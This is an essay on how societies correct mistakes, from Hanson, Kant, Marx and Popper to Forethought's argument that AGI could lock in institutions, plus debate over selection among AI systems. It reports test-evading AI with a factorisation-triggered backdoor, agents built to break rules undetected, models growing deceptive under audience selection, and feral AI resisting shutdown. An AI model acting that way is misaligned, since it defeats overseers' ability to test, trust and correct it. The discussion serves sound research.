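Hanson largely accepts that the loss depends on what a person values. He told Ivan that anyone who doesn't care whether democracy, gender equality or open inquiry lasts has little reason to worry. He describes the Amish and Haredim as good, reliable people, but they don't share his attachment to open intellectual inquiry. He doesn't expect extinction, and he doubts that anyone can preserve a whole culture as it is. He advises choosing the few things one cares about most and attaching them to a way of life that can survive.

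Hanson's other answer, which doesn't depend on liking liberal society, is that the Amish and Haredim would eventually develop technology, grow rich, trade over long distances and merge into a shared culture of their own, and then they too would drift and decline. An earlier post, *What If Culture Is Unstable?* (2023), describes a general cycle in which small, poor societies stay functional under strong selection, a few of them become large and rich, and these then drift into dysfunction. On this account, selection removes failed cultures without fixing the weakness that made them fail. In a post of October 2026, Hanson warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

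Hanson thinks that nature corrects mistakes by the standard of survival, but slowly and only for a while. By his own values, the correction would be a disaster, so he wants people to steer culture deliberately. His preferred tool is futarchy, a form of government in which people choose goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. Since few people would make sacrifices to "prevent cultural drift", he suggests a more inspiring goal that a declining civilisation couldn't reach, such as a million people living in space.

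### What human-level AI would change

Cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers and keep the economy and innovation growing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson doubts such AI will arrive in the 50 to 100 years before innovation stalls. The paper calls his view pessimistic given recent progress.

AI would not automatically end cultural drift. Hanson expects AI systems to take their norms from human culture, so their norms could drift as ours do. He told Ivan that their owners could copy them until their wages fell to subsistence, which would restore strong selection pressure. But copying would directly improve only that one of the four quantities in the table. AI systems might still have no more cultural variety than people, would have to adapt to even faster change, and might inherit our taste for cultural activism.

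Hanson is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. He argues that most people refuse to let markets run things like government or child-rearing, but seem willing to let them run much of the world of AI. Competition for profit could then push AI cultures to adapt. He thinks people might prevent this if they love AIs enough to shield them from markets, or fear them enough to force them to follow human culture. In the second case, AI norms would decline along with ours.

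A reader commenting on the post asks why anyone would want "more adaptive" AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out altogether. The reader also distinguishes meanings of "adaptive" that Hanson conflates. An AI system may be adaptive in that it earns money, so its owner runs more copies, without helping any human culture last. The market would then correct AI cultures toward profit, and might remove humans along with other costs.

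### Kant's guarantee of peace

Older theories of progress don't require societies to die. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that nature develops human abilities through conflict. People need one another's company, but each also wants everything his own way. Kant called this combination "unsocial sociability" and thought that without it people would have lived as contentedly as sheep and left their talents unused. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light.

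Kant expected states to learn in the same way. Wars, the expense of preparing for them and the exhaustion that follows would finally drive states to give up their lawless freedom and join a federation. He added that they could have learned this through reason, without so much sad experience.

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues that nature guarantees lasting peace. The threat of war forces even selfish people to accept laws, and Kant thought that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because a good constitution makes selfish aims check one another. Trade gives governments a financial interest in peace. Differences of language and religion help keep peoples apart and prevent a single empire, which Kant thought would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

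Part of Kant's argument is that if a war requires the citizens' consent, they will hesitate, because they will have to fight it, finance it and repair the damage. A ruler who treats the state as his property can declare war without giving up his banquets or hunts. Kant therefore wanted every state to have a republican constitution, meaning representative government with the executive separate from the legislature.

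Kant's guarantee of peace is weaker than it sounds. He denied that it lets anyone predict when peace will come, but thought it made peace likely enough that people have a duty to work for it. In his 1784 essay, he also considered whether states might collide at random, like particles of matter, until they happened to form an arrangement that could sustain itself. This would be a kind of selection without purpose, and he thought such luck would hardly ever occur. Without his belief that nature has aims, only pressures towards peace remain. They may be real, but other pressures work against them, and nothing ensures that peace will result.

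### Marx and the growth of production

Karl Marx explained historical change by how people make a living. In his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, he distinguished a society's productive forces, such as its tools and technical skills, from its relations of production, which determine who owns and controls those forces. He argued that a set of relations first helps the forces grow but later holds them back, and a period of social revolution then begins. Marx took this theory, known as historical materialism, to imply that capitalism would give way as feudalism had.

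Marx wrote that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. On this theory, an order that disappears was not exactly a mistake. Feudalism, for example, suited its time and failed by lasting too long. People make the correction through class struggle, though most of them don't intend the historical result. The productive forces determine which relations of production survive, so the standard is whether an order lets production grow. Marx also expected the end of capitalism to free workers from exploitation, but that requires a further argument about what growth in production does for people.

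Marx left more room for failure than his reputation suggests. *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, says that class struggles can end in the common ruin of the contending classes. In an 1877 letter about Russia, he objected when a critic treated his account of capitalism in western Europe as a path that fate imposes on every people.

### Popper's objection and a reply

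In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked every theory that claims to predict the course of history. His central argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, no one can predict the future course of history.

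The argument depends mainly on the second step. A person who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper also distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which last only as long as the circumstances that produce them. He gave the example of population growth, which might persist for hundreds or even thousands of years and then change within a decade. The distinction applies to Hanson's calculation as well as to Marx, because the doubling of the Amish population is a trend.

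Marx's defenders can answer that a prediction about history need not specify any discovery. A locksmith who doesn't know how thieves will open a new lock may still be confident that they will eventually learn to. G. A. Cohen gave this reply a basis in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), where he argued that productive forces tend to grow because people live in scarcity, are intelligent enough to find improvements and rational enough to adopt them. That supports a claim about the direction of history that doesn't depend on what people will invent. Popper himself allowed that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions.

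The reply supports the claim that production tends to grow, but not the prediction of a particular outcome. Which institutions suit a future technology depends on what the technology is, and Popper thought nobody could know that in advance. A defender can predict that some order will replace an obstructive one, but has much less reason to predict that the new order will be freer or more just. Popper thought people could correct mistakes through reforms small enough for them to see the effects and reverse them, and through elections that remove bad governments without bloodshed.

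### Correction by reflection

If moral error comes from ignorance, bias or poor reasoning, better thinking might remove it without any society having to fail. People, AI systems, or people with AI advisers might do this thinking. What would make them agree depends on what moral claims are about.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, good reasoners might agree on ethics for the same reason they agree on arithmetic. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), hoped that nearly everyone would reach similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He regarded deep disagreement under these conditions as a threat to his view.

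Moral truths, if they exist, would help correct human mistakes only if people or AI systems discovered them and acted on them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI system could understand every moral argument and still pursue something else. A moral realist who expects AI systems to converge on moral goals has to explain why moral knowledge would motivate them.

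Peter Railton's essay *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a social pressure that could correct some human mistakes. He connects what is morally right with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group's members have a reason to be discontented, and their unrest may force the society to take those interests into account. This pressure works even on rulers who never read moral philosophy, but it depends on the group's power to make trouble. Railton did not claim that it guarantees progress.

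On a subjectivist view, what is right or good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, so there is no independent moral truth. People can still be mistaken, because they may want something they would reject if they knew more and thought more clearly. Two people could each correct all their own mistakes and still disagree. They would converge only if they started with similar deep concerns or if reflection changed their concerns in similar ways.

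Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to AI. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be, wherever those extrapolated wishes agree. Nobody has been able to test how far they would agree, so it is unclear how much guidance they would give.

Agreement is also weaker evidence under real conditions than under Parfit's ideal ones. People who hear the same persuasive adviser may agree because they have all adopted its errors. A group that reflects and therefore gives up a competitive advantage may also lose influence to one that never reflected, just as the firm that spent heavily on safety lost its market.

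### What correction requires

These theories disagree about what does the correcting, but they depend on similar conditions:

- Someone has to survive the mistake. Kant warned that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only in the vast graveyard of the human race.
- There has to be an alternative that can spread. Hanson needs cultures with different norms, Marx needs a class able to build a new order, and people who reflect need arguments that they haven't already accepted.
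- The comparison has to happen many times, since a single result may be luck. If the better of two norms gives its society a 60% chance of winning any one contest, a single contest favours the worse norm 40% of the time. Over 101 independent contests, the worse norm wins a majority about 2% of the time.
- Correction has to arrive before the damage is irreversible or conditions have changed again. The Xhosa of southern Africa, who killed their cattle because of a prophecy in 1856–57, learned that it was false when they were already starving. The Amish replacement that Hanson projects would take nearly three centuries, about as long as the whole change from peasant villages to the modern world.
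- The costs have to reach those who make the mistake, or people who can make them stop. Citizens who must fight a war have a reason to vote against it that Kant's hunting ruler lacks. Railton's mechanism fails for anyone who can't cause unrest, and that includes animals and everyone who is not yet born.

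## The view that advanced AI could put an outcome beyond correction

Correcting a mistake requires an alternative to the existing order and time for that alternative to spread. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would let a powerful enough institution prevent any alternative from replacing it for millions of years. If the institution's founders had made a mistake, no rival or later generation could undo it.

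Forethought defines lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead reserves the term for features that are almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids that definition because it requires deciding who counts as able to make a change. For example, a ruler might be able to free his subjects but certain never to do it. The drawback of Forethought's definition is that it treats a rash decision the same as one that a society reached after long thought and is unlikely to revise.

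Forethought claims that three things would be feasible if AGI existed, even if AI weren't much more intelligent than people. First, people could store detailed values without losing any detail. Second, with enough investment, they could build an institution of AI systems that competently pursues those values until something outside the institution stops it. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

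### Why past regimes ended

No government has lasted anything like a million years. Forethought replies that past governments fell for reasons that might not apply in future, and discusses four of those reasons.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious check on a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire survived for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Forethought gives little weight to the fact that none has ever existed, because one has been technologically feasible for only a short time.

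Rulers also grow old and die. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to 80,000 Hours (2018), he thought that if Stalin's life-extension programme had succeeded, there was an 80% chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees. Forethought reports that he estimated ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule of about 12 years, and found that most dictators lose power to the dangerous people around them.

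Another study suggests that a ruler's death changes less than one might expect. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases. But a regime can outlive its leader and still change course, as China's did after Mao, so the finding doesn't refute Caplan's point about ideology.

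Sandberg's low figure also partly reflects the other dangers that dictators face. Suppose a ruler has a 6% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2% chance of dying of old age. His expected reign is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years. Ending ageing would raise it to 1/0.06, or 16.7 years, a gain of about four years. If he were safe from rivals, his expected reign would be 50 years, and ending ageing would remove the only remaining limit in this example. Ending ageing might therefore matter much more to a ruler who had already dealt with his rivals.

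New technology can also change which values spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented every major technology. Forethought thinks they could stop earlier if one coalition had most of the power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. An invention would then have to give the coalition's opponents an implausibly large advantage to end its dominance.

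AGI could also weaken the connection between values and success. A monarchy may need subjects with religious beliefs that justify the king's rule, because people tend to object to inequality. An AI system that shared the king's goal would not need those beliefs. If AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals, values would not covary with success, so the selection term of the Price equation would be zero for values.

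Coups and revolutions have destroyed many states from within. Some succeeded because the army or security forces took part or stood aside. An institution that used loyal AI systems as its army and security forces would avoid this danger. If it were also far stronger than its population, an uprising without the AI systems' help would be hopeless.

Forethought concludes only that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. For an institution to last a million years on average, all the remaining dangers, including any that nobody has thought of yet, must together have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of ending it in any year.

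### Preserving values as information

Written records preserve only part of what their writers valued. The Bible's writers still influence the world, but they didn't record enough for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. Forethought suggests storing values in minds instead. With whole-brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular human brain in software, later generations could question emulations of the founders. Without it, an AI system could spend a long time with the founders, learning how they would want it to handle difficult cases. The values might include a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or a commitment to democratic decisions.

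A mind in a computer is a very long string of digits, and hardware occasionally changes one by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each digit and trust the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong in a given period, independently of the others, and that a repair after each period resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same period. If p is the chance that one copy fails, this has a probability of

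**3p²(1 − p) + p³,**

which is about 3 in a million when p is 0.001. With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability is about 1 in 100 million. If each period is a day, the results over 1,000 years are very different:

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails on a given day | Chance of no failure in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 33% |
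| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.6% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 99.999% |

If errors were never repaired, each copy would have a 50% chance of being wrong after 693 days, and a vote among five would be no better than tossing a coin.

A reader asked how much storage it would take to preserve a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, for a billion years. Lukas Finnveden, lead author of Forethought's report, based his answer on an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single copy of a bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving the billion years. With three copies and daily repair, the petabyte would still contain a million or more errors, but with five copies it would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. He then added five backups in different places to guard against accidents such as earthquakes, for a total of 25 petabytes. The estimate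 assumes a civilisation that keeps supplying electricity and replacing old hardware.

The same reader wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on redundancy would fall behind a less careful rival. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if it applied to all data, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources. The rival might also want reliable copying, because random errors could harm it much as cancer harms a body, splitting it into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer.

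All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If some event in the earlier example had a 1-in-100,000 chance per period of damaging every copy at once, the chance of failure could never fall below 1 in 100,000, however many copies there were. Keeping copies far apart protects them against earthquakes and fires, but not against a deliberate attack on all of them.

### Copying without evolution

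Reliable copying also leaves less variation for natural selection to act on. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) responds to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that selection pressure would exist wherever resources were limited and competing actors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objected that this doesn't address how strong the pressure would be.

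The covariance in the Price equation shrinks if the variants are nearly identical. Yudkowsky imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves from instructions encrypted so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole message. An error would therefore ruin the instructions instead of producing a slightly different competitor.

A mistake in assembly might still pass from one machine to the next without any change in the instructions. Yudkowsky supposes that such a mistake lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. This is an advantage of one part in 100 million, so the population would have to double about 100 million times before the faster type doubled its numbers relative to the slower one. But only about 266 doublings would turn one machine into 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The machines would run out of material long before the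 advantage became noticeable. Selection could continue after that only if many machines kept dying and making room for new ones.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about companies. Bad companies go bankrupt, but a company's offshoots don't resemble it closely, so the effects of selection soon fade. DNA is copied far more faithfully, with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. This allows a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. He therefore attributes most of companies' complex features to human planning.

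His argument is about whether evolution could produce complex adaptations. A reader pointed out that one simple change can cause a disaster. If an error disabled the circuit that stops a machine from copying itself, its descendants could multiply without limit. The reader's other example was Hanson's space settlers, among whom selection could favour a rare type that already existed. Near-perfect copying prevents new variants, but it doesn't remove differences that were there from the start. One of two rival institutions could outgrow the other even if both preserved their values exactly.

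### Keeping AI systems loyal

An institution would also need its AI systems to be aligned with its values, meaning that they pursue the goals it intends, and to stay aligned as they learn. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has solved alignment, but suspects that enough time and effort would produce a solution. It adds that if people kept building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving the problem, misaligned AI might permanently take control.

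Forethought is less certain that an AI system's goals can be preserved than that stored data can, because error correction protects data but doesn't stop goals from changing through learning. If engineers could keep the goals in a separate file, they would only have to protect that file. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought spread throughout the mind. If AI goals are similar, new experiences might change them.

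Forethought proposes giving more power to systems that have changed little than to systems that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start an original copy of the mind that stores its values, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. It could present the arguments to several copies in different orders. If their answers differed, the order would be affecting the result, which would be a sign of drift.

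Systems that do routine work could return often to a tested state. A system that does research has to remember what it has learned, so copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject would instead have to approve each new idea or design. Supervisors could also retest the research system's motives from time to time.

Testing may not expose a disloyal system, because the system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Testers who were at least as capable as the system should usually notice anything that could give the test away, but some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working backwards from the product can be practically impossible. A system could therefore behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular huge number, and testers who didn't know the factors could never trigger the bad behaviour.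 Forethought proposes supervising the system closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and using tools that read its internal computations. It thinks an institution willing to pay for transparency could more likely than not achieve a high degree of it.

A majority vote among AI systems could remove random changes in their goals, but not a flaw they all share. One reader of the report imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems discovers an argument for a design that supposedly produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a weakness in reasoning that is widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new design actually produces something else. Adding more voters with the same weakness would not help, because their errors would not be independent.

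Finnveden replied that a civilisation could have many different people and AI systems check such arguments under different conditions. He thought competent, open-minded civilisations would probably reach correct answers where correctness is well defined, but he was less optimistic about civilisations attached to their current views.

An institution could also refuse to hear dangerous arguments, even if this halted progress in philosophy. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress too, to avoid situations its founders hadn't considered. Finnveden thought it would be a bad idea to keep all AI systems from doing work that resembled ethics or philosophy, but an institution could still do it. Its values could then remain stable even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

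This option also affects how many different values could last. If careful reflection leads to the same conclusions from any starting point, an institution that kept reflecting would eventually reach them. Forethought accepts that, in this case, only institutions that refused some kinds of philosophical inquiry could preserve a wide variety of values.

### Surviving disasters and preventing rivals

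The last part of the argument assumes an institution that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to stay in control. Forethought calls this a dominant institution.

Natural disasters probably wouldn't destroy the institution. Forethought cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate never changed, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, since biological diseases wouldn't infect it, and nuclear power could keep it running if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sunlight. In one or two billion years, the changing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, but the institution could have spread to other solar systems by then.

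To prevent rebellion, the institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that Forethought considers probably comparable to a human brain's or greater. At that price, watching one person all year would cost about $88,000. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slow end of that range, the cost would fall to about $400 a year after 30 years. AGI would probably also make society much richer.

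Forethought doubts that such extreme surveillance would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop people from acquiring very destructive weapons or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It is most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one.

An institution could resist rebellions, coups and invasions but still let people change it by voting or through moral reflection. Forethought thinks this kind of stability might be good, partly because it could stop someone else from locking in worse values. People could then correct mistakes, but only by methods the founders had approved.

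Alien civilisations are the main exception to the argument, since they might be at least as powerful as the institution. Forethought cites models in which humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he concludes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the question is not whether lock-in could last forever. A mistake could still affect everyone who lives before then.

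Forethought is most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while giving up all growth and progress. Forethought is less sure about trillions of years, which would require space travel and might bring unpredictable physical events. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but admits that it cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

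### From feasible to likely

Forethought's report gives some reasons why people might create lasting stability. Some authoritarian rulers have wanted to influence the distant future, and other groups might want to protect basic rights or make sure that nobody ever uses a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Even a small annual chance of entering a state that the world would never leave would also add up over time. If that chance were 0.1%, the total chance would be 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But this assumes that the annual chance stays constant, and rivals who block one another's plans might keep it close to zero.

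The philosopher William MacAskill makes a stronger claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence and predictably change how good the future is. For example, if the United States or China became dominant after AGI, which country won could make a lasting difference even if its system of government later changed many times. MacAskill is responding to people who think that the effects of everything we do now, apart from preventing extinction, will fade over time.

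He describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies in several places and periodically run the original to check that its successors had remained faithful. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the US constitution. Lock-in wouldn't necessarily require a single world power. Two countries could use AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely if each could verify what the other's military and police systems were loyal to.

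MacAskill also points out that a dictatorship might not need to control unhappy subjects, because its rulers could design AI citizens, and perhaps eventually human children, to approve of the regime. The discontent that Peter Railton saw as a pressure on unjust societies would disappear while the injustice remained. Even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress, which may depend on new generations not fully sharing their parents' views. Adults might also modify themselves. A religious believer, for instance, could choose a faith that no evidence would shake.

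Another possibility is defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Assadi treats a strong defensive advantage as a way to escape competition. MacAskill adds that such an advantage could preserve whatever distribution of resources existed when it began. If star systems were easy to defend and belonged to whoever arrived first, the groups most powerful when large-scale settlement began could keep nearly all the resources indefinitely. This could happen surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

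Leaders could achieve permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the decisive moment might come well before the technology for permanent lock-in exists.

The idea depends on the leaders becoming more secure at each stage. If they had a 90% chance of success at every stage, they would have only about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or some 10,000 years, and they would eventually fail. If their chance of failure started at 10% but halved at every stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never failing. The second pattern would be more plausible if AI systems kept getting more reliable and rivals kept getting weaker, and less plausible if new threats appeared.

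MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In support, he cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also argues that people who gain power usually try to keep it. The one-third figure is a personal judgment, and even if it is right, most of the uncertainty would remain at the end of the century.

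Later writing also uses "lock-in" for shorter periods. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, says MacAskill's "persistent path-dependence" might be more precise, but still uses "lock-in" to mean a feature of the world, typically a harmful part of human culture, that stays stable for centuries or longer. A bad social order that lasted 300 years, or about ten generations, would qualify even if something eventually corrected it.

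Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, suggests making commitments explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open. An emergency government might, for example, have to give up its powers after ten years. But this would work only if its leaders couldn't use those ten years to cancel the deadline.

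## Whether AI systems will evolve freely or be bred

An institution meant to last for millions of years would depend on loyal AI systems, and so would a government that relied on AI to run its services and hoped to reverse its own mistakes next year. In both cases, people would have to control which AI systems run, how many copies exist and what the next version is like. Some researchers expect competition to take that control away, while others expect people to keep it, much as farmers decide which cattle breed.

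### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

The best-known case for the first view is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others. They can do this without intending to, as a cuckoo does when it lays an egg in another bird's nest.

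Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want them for different jobs. Each version will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods even when they train a system from scratch. And some systems will spread more than others, because people copy what works. He cites Microsoft's decision to retire Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a rival helped spread Chrome's design.

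Competition between firms and between armies creates the selection pressure. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents open-ended goals, such as designing a new car, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can and more, so they tend to do better. Meanwhile, companies check their agents' work less and less, because months go by without an error and checking costs money. Firms that keep checking closely lose business to their competitors. A developer who builds a kind and honest system can't solve the problem alone, because somebody else can build a less kind one that outcompetes it.

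He expects all this to happen fast, since selection depends on the number of generations and an AI generation might take only minutes. Even a small advantage could then be enough for a trait to take over. If bending the rules gave an agent 2% more copies per round, rule-benders would go from half of the population to 99% in about 232 rounds, or four and a half years if firms replaced their agents every week. But such a small advantage would also be easy to cancel if somebody could identify the rule-benders. By the restoration threshold worked out earlier, correcting about 2% of them each round would be enough.

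Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He discusses ways to design AI systems' motives, limit their actions and build institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle.

His first premise is easy to accept, partly because Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Breakfast cereals meet them too, since they vary, resemble their predecessors and sell in different quantities. Meeting the conditions shows that selection can act on AI systems, but not which traits it will favour, so the case for selfishness has to depend on the second premise.

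### Blind selection and breeding

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. To show that selection acts on AI, he uses a definition broad enough to include dog breeding. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without breeders.

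The article borrows the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a feature that comes in degrees, such as the accuracy of copying, or how much success depends on an individual's traits rather than luck. Populations in one region are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, with many small variations and gradual change. Populations elsewhere meet Lewontin's conditions only marginally.

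AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. They also replace whole designs at once. Above all, people with some foresight decide which variants to make and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of which to keep matters most, and the more that intelligent agents direct this choice, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild.

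All three of Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs, yet selection has favoured something close to the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least prevent it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been much more like dogs. People decided to build GPT-5. It did not descend from a GPT-4 that had competed with other language models in the wild. People also decide which systems to release or withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

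Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the results depend on what the breeder wants. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Such systems would be dangerous because people chose to make them so, not because selection had escaped human control.

Hendrycks could object that no single breeder controls a market, but Boudry and Friederich argue that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety, and a serious failure can ruin one. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they see no reason why either difficulty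 should favour selfishness in particular.

The airline example depends on passengers noticing crashes and being among the victims. Buyers of AI may not notice a subtle fault, and someone else may suffer from it. Boudry and Friederich also discuss an intermediate case that Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the individuals they like, without planning the result. The article mentions potato breeders whose plants turned poisonous. A market for AI might work this way, with customers choosing systems for one quality and getting another along with it.

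### Selection by an audience

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University looked for such side effects in an experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025). They had small language models write sales pitches, political campaign messages and social media posts about news stories. Another language model simulated an audience of people with different backgrounds, who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the small models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the reasons the audience gave.

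The models became more successful and less honest:

| Contest | Gain in success | What rose along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way despite instructions to be truthful. Nobody, including the audience, wanted deception, but deceptive messages won more often, so training made them more common.

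This supports Hendrycks on one important point, that selection by people can favour traits the same people would reject if they saw them clearly. It does not show AI evolving against its makers' wishes. The messages competed, but the models didn't copy themselves, and El and Zou could have stopped or changed the training at any time. The simulated customers also couldn't return a faulty product, warn their friends or sue. These pressures made airlines safer, and an experiment that included them might have a different result. The percentages are also relative changes, so although disinformation on social media nearly tripled, it may have started from a low level.

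### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warn that AI may soon become able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense, with selection acting on its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which it runs. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the open environment selects among them. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral, the word for domestic animals that have escaped and breed without human control.

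Both sides now agree that the two scenarios are very different. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded most of Hendrycks's argument about feral AI. They agreed that if AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations without supervision, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The two sides disagree about how close this scenario is and whether breeding would prevent it.

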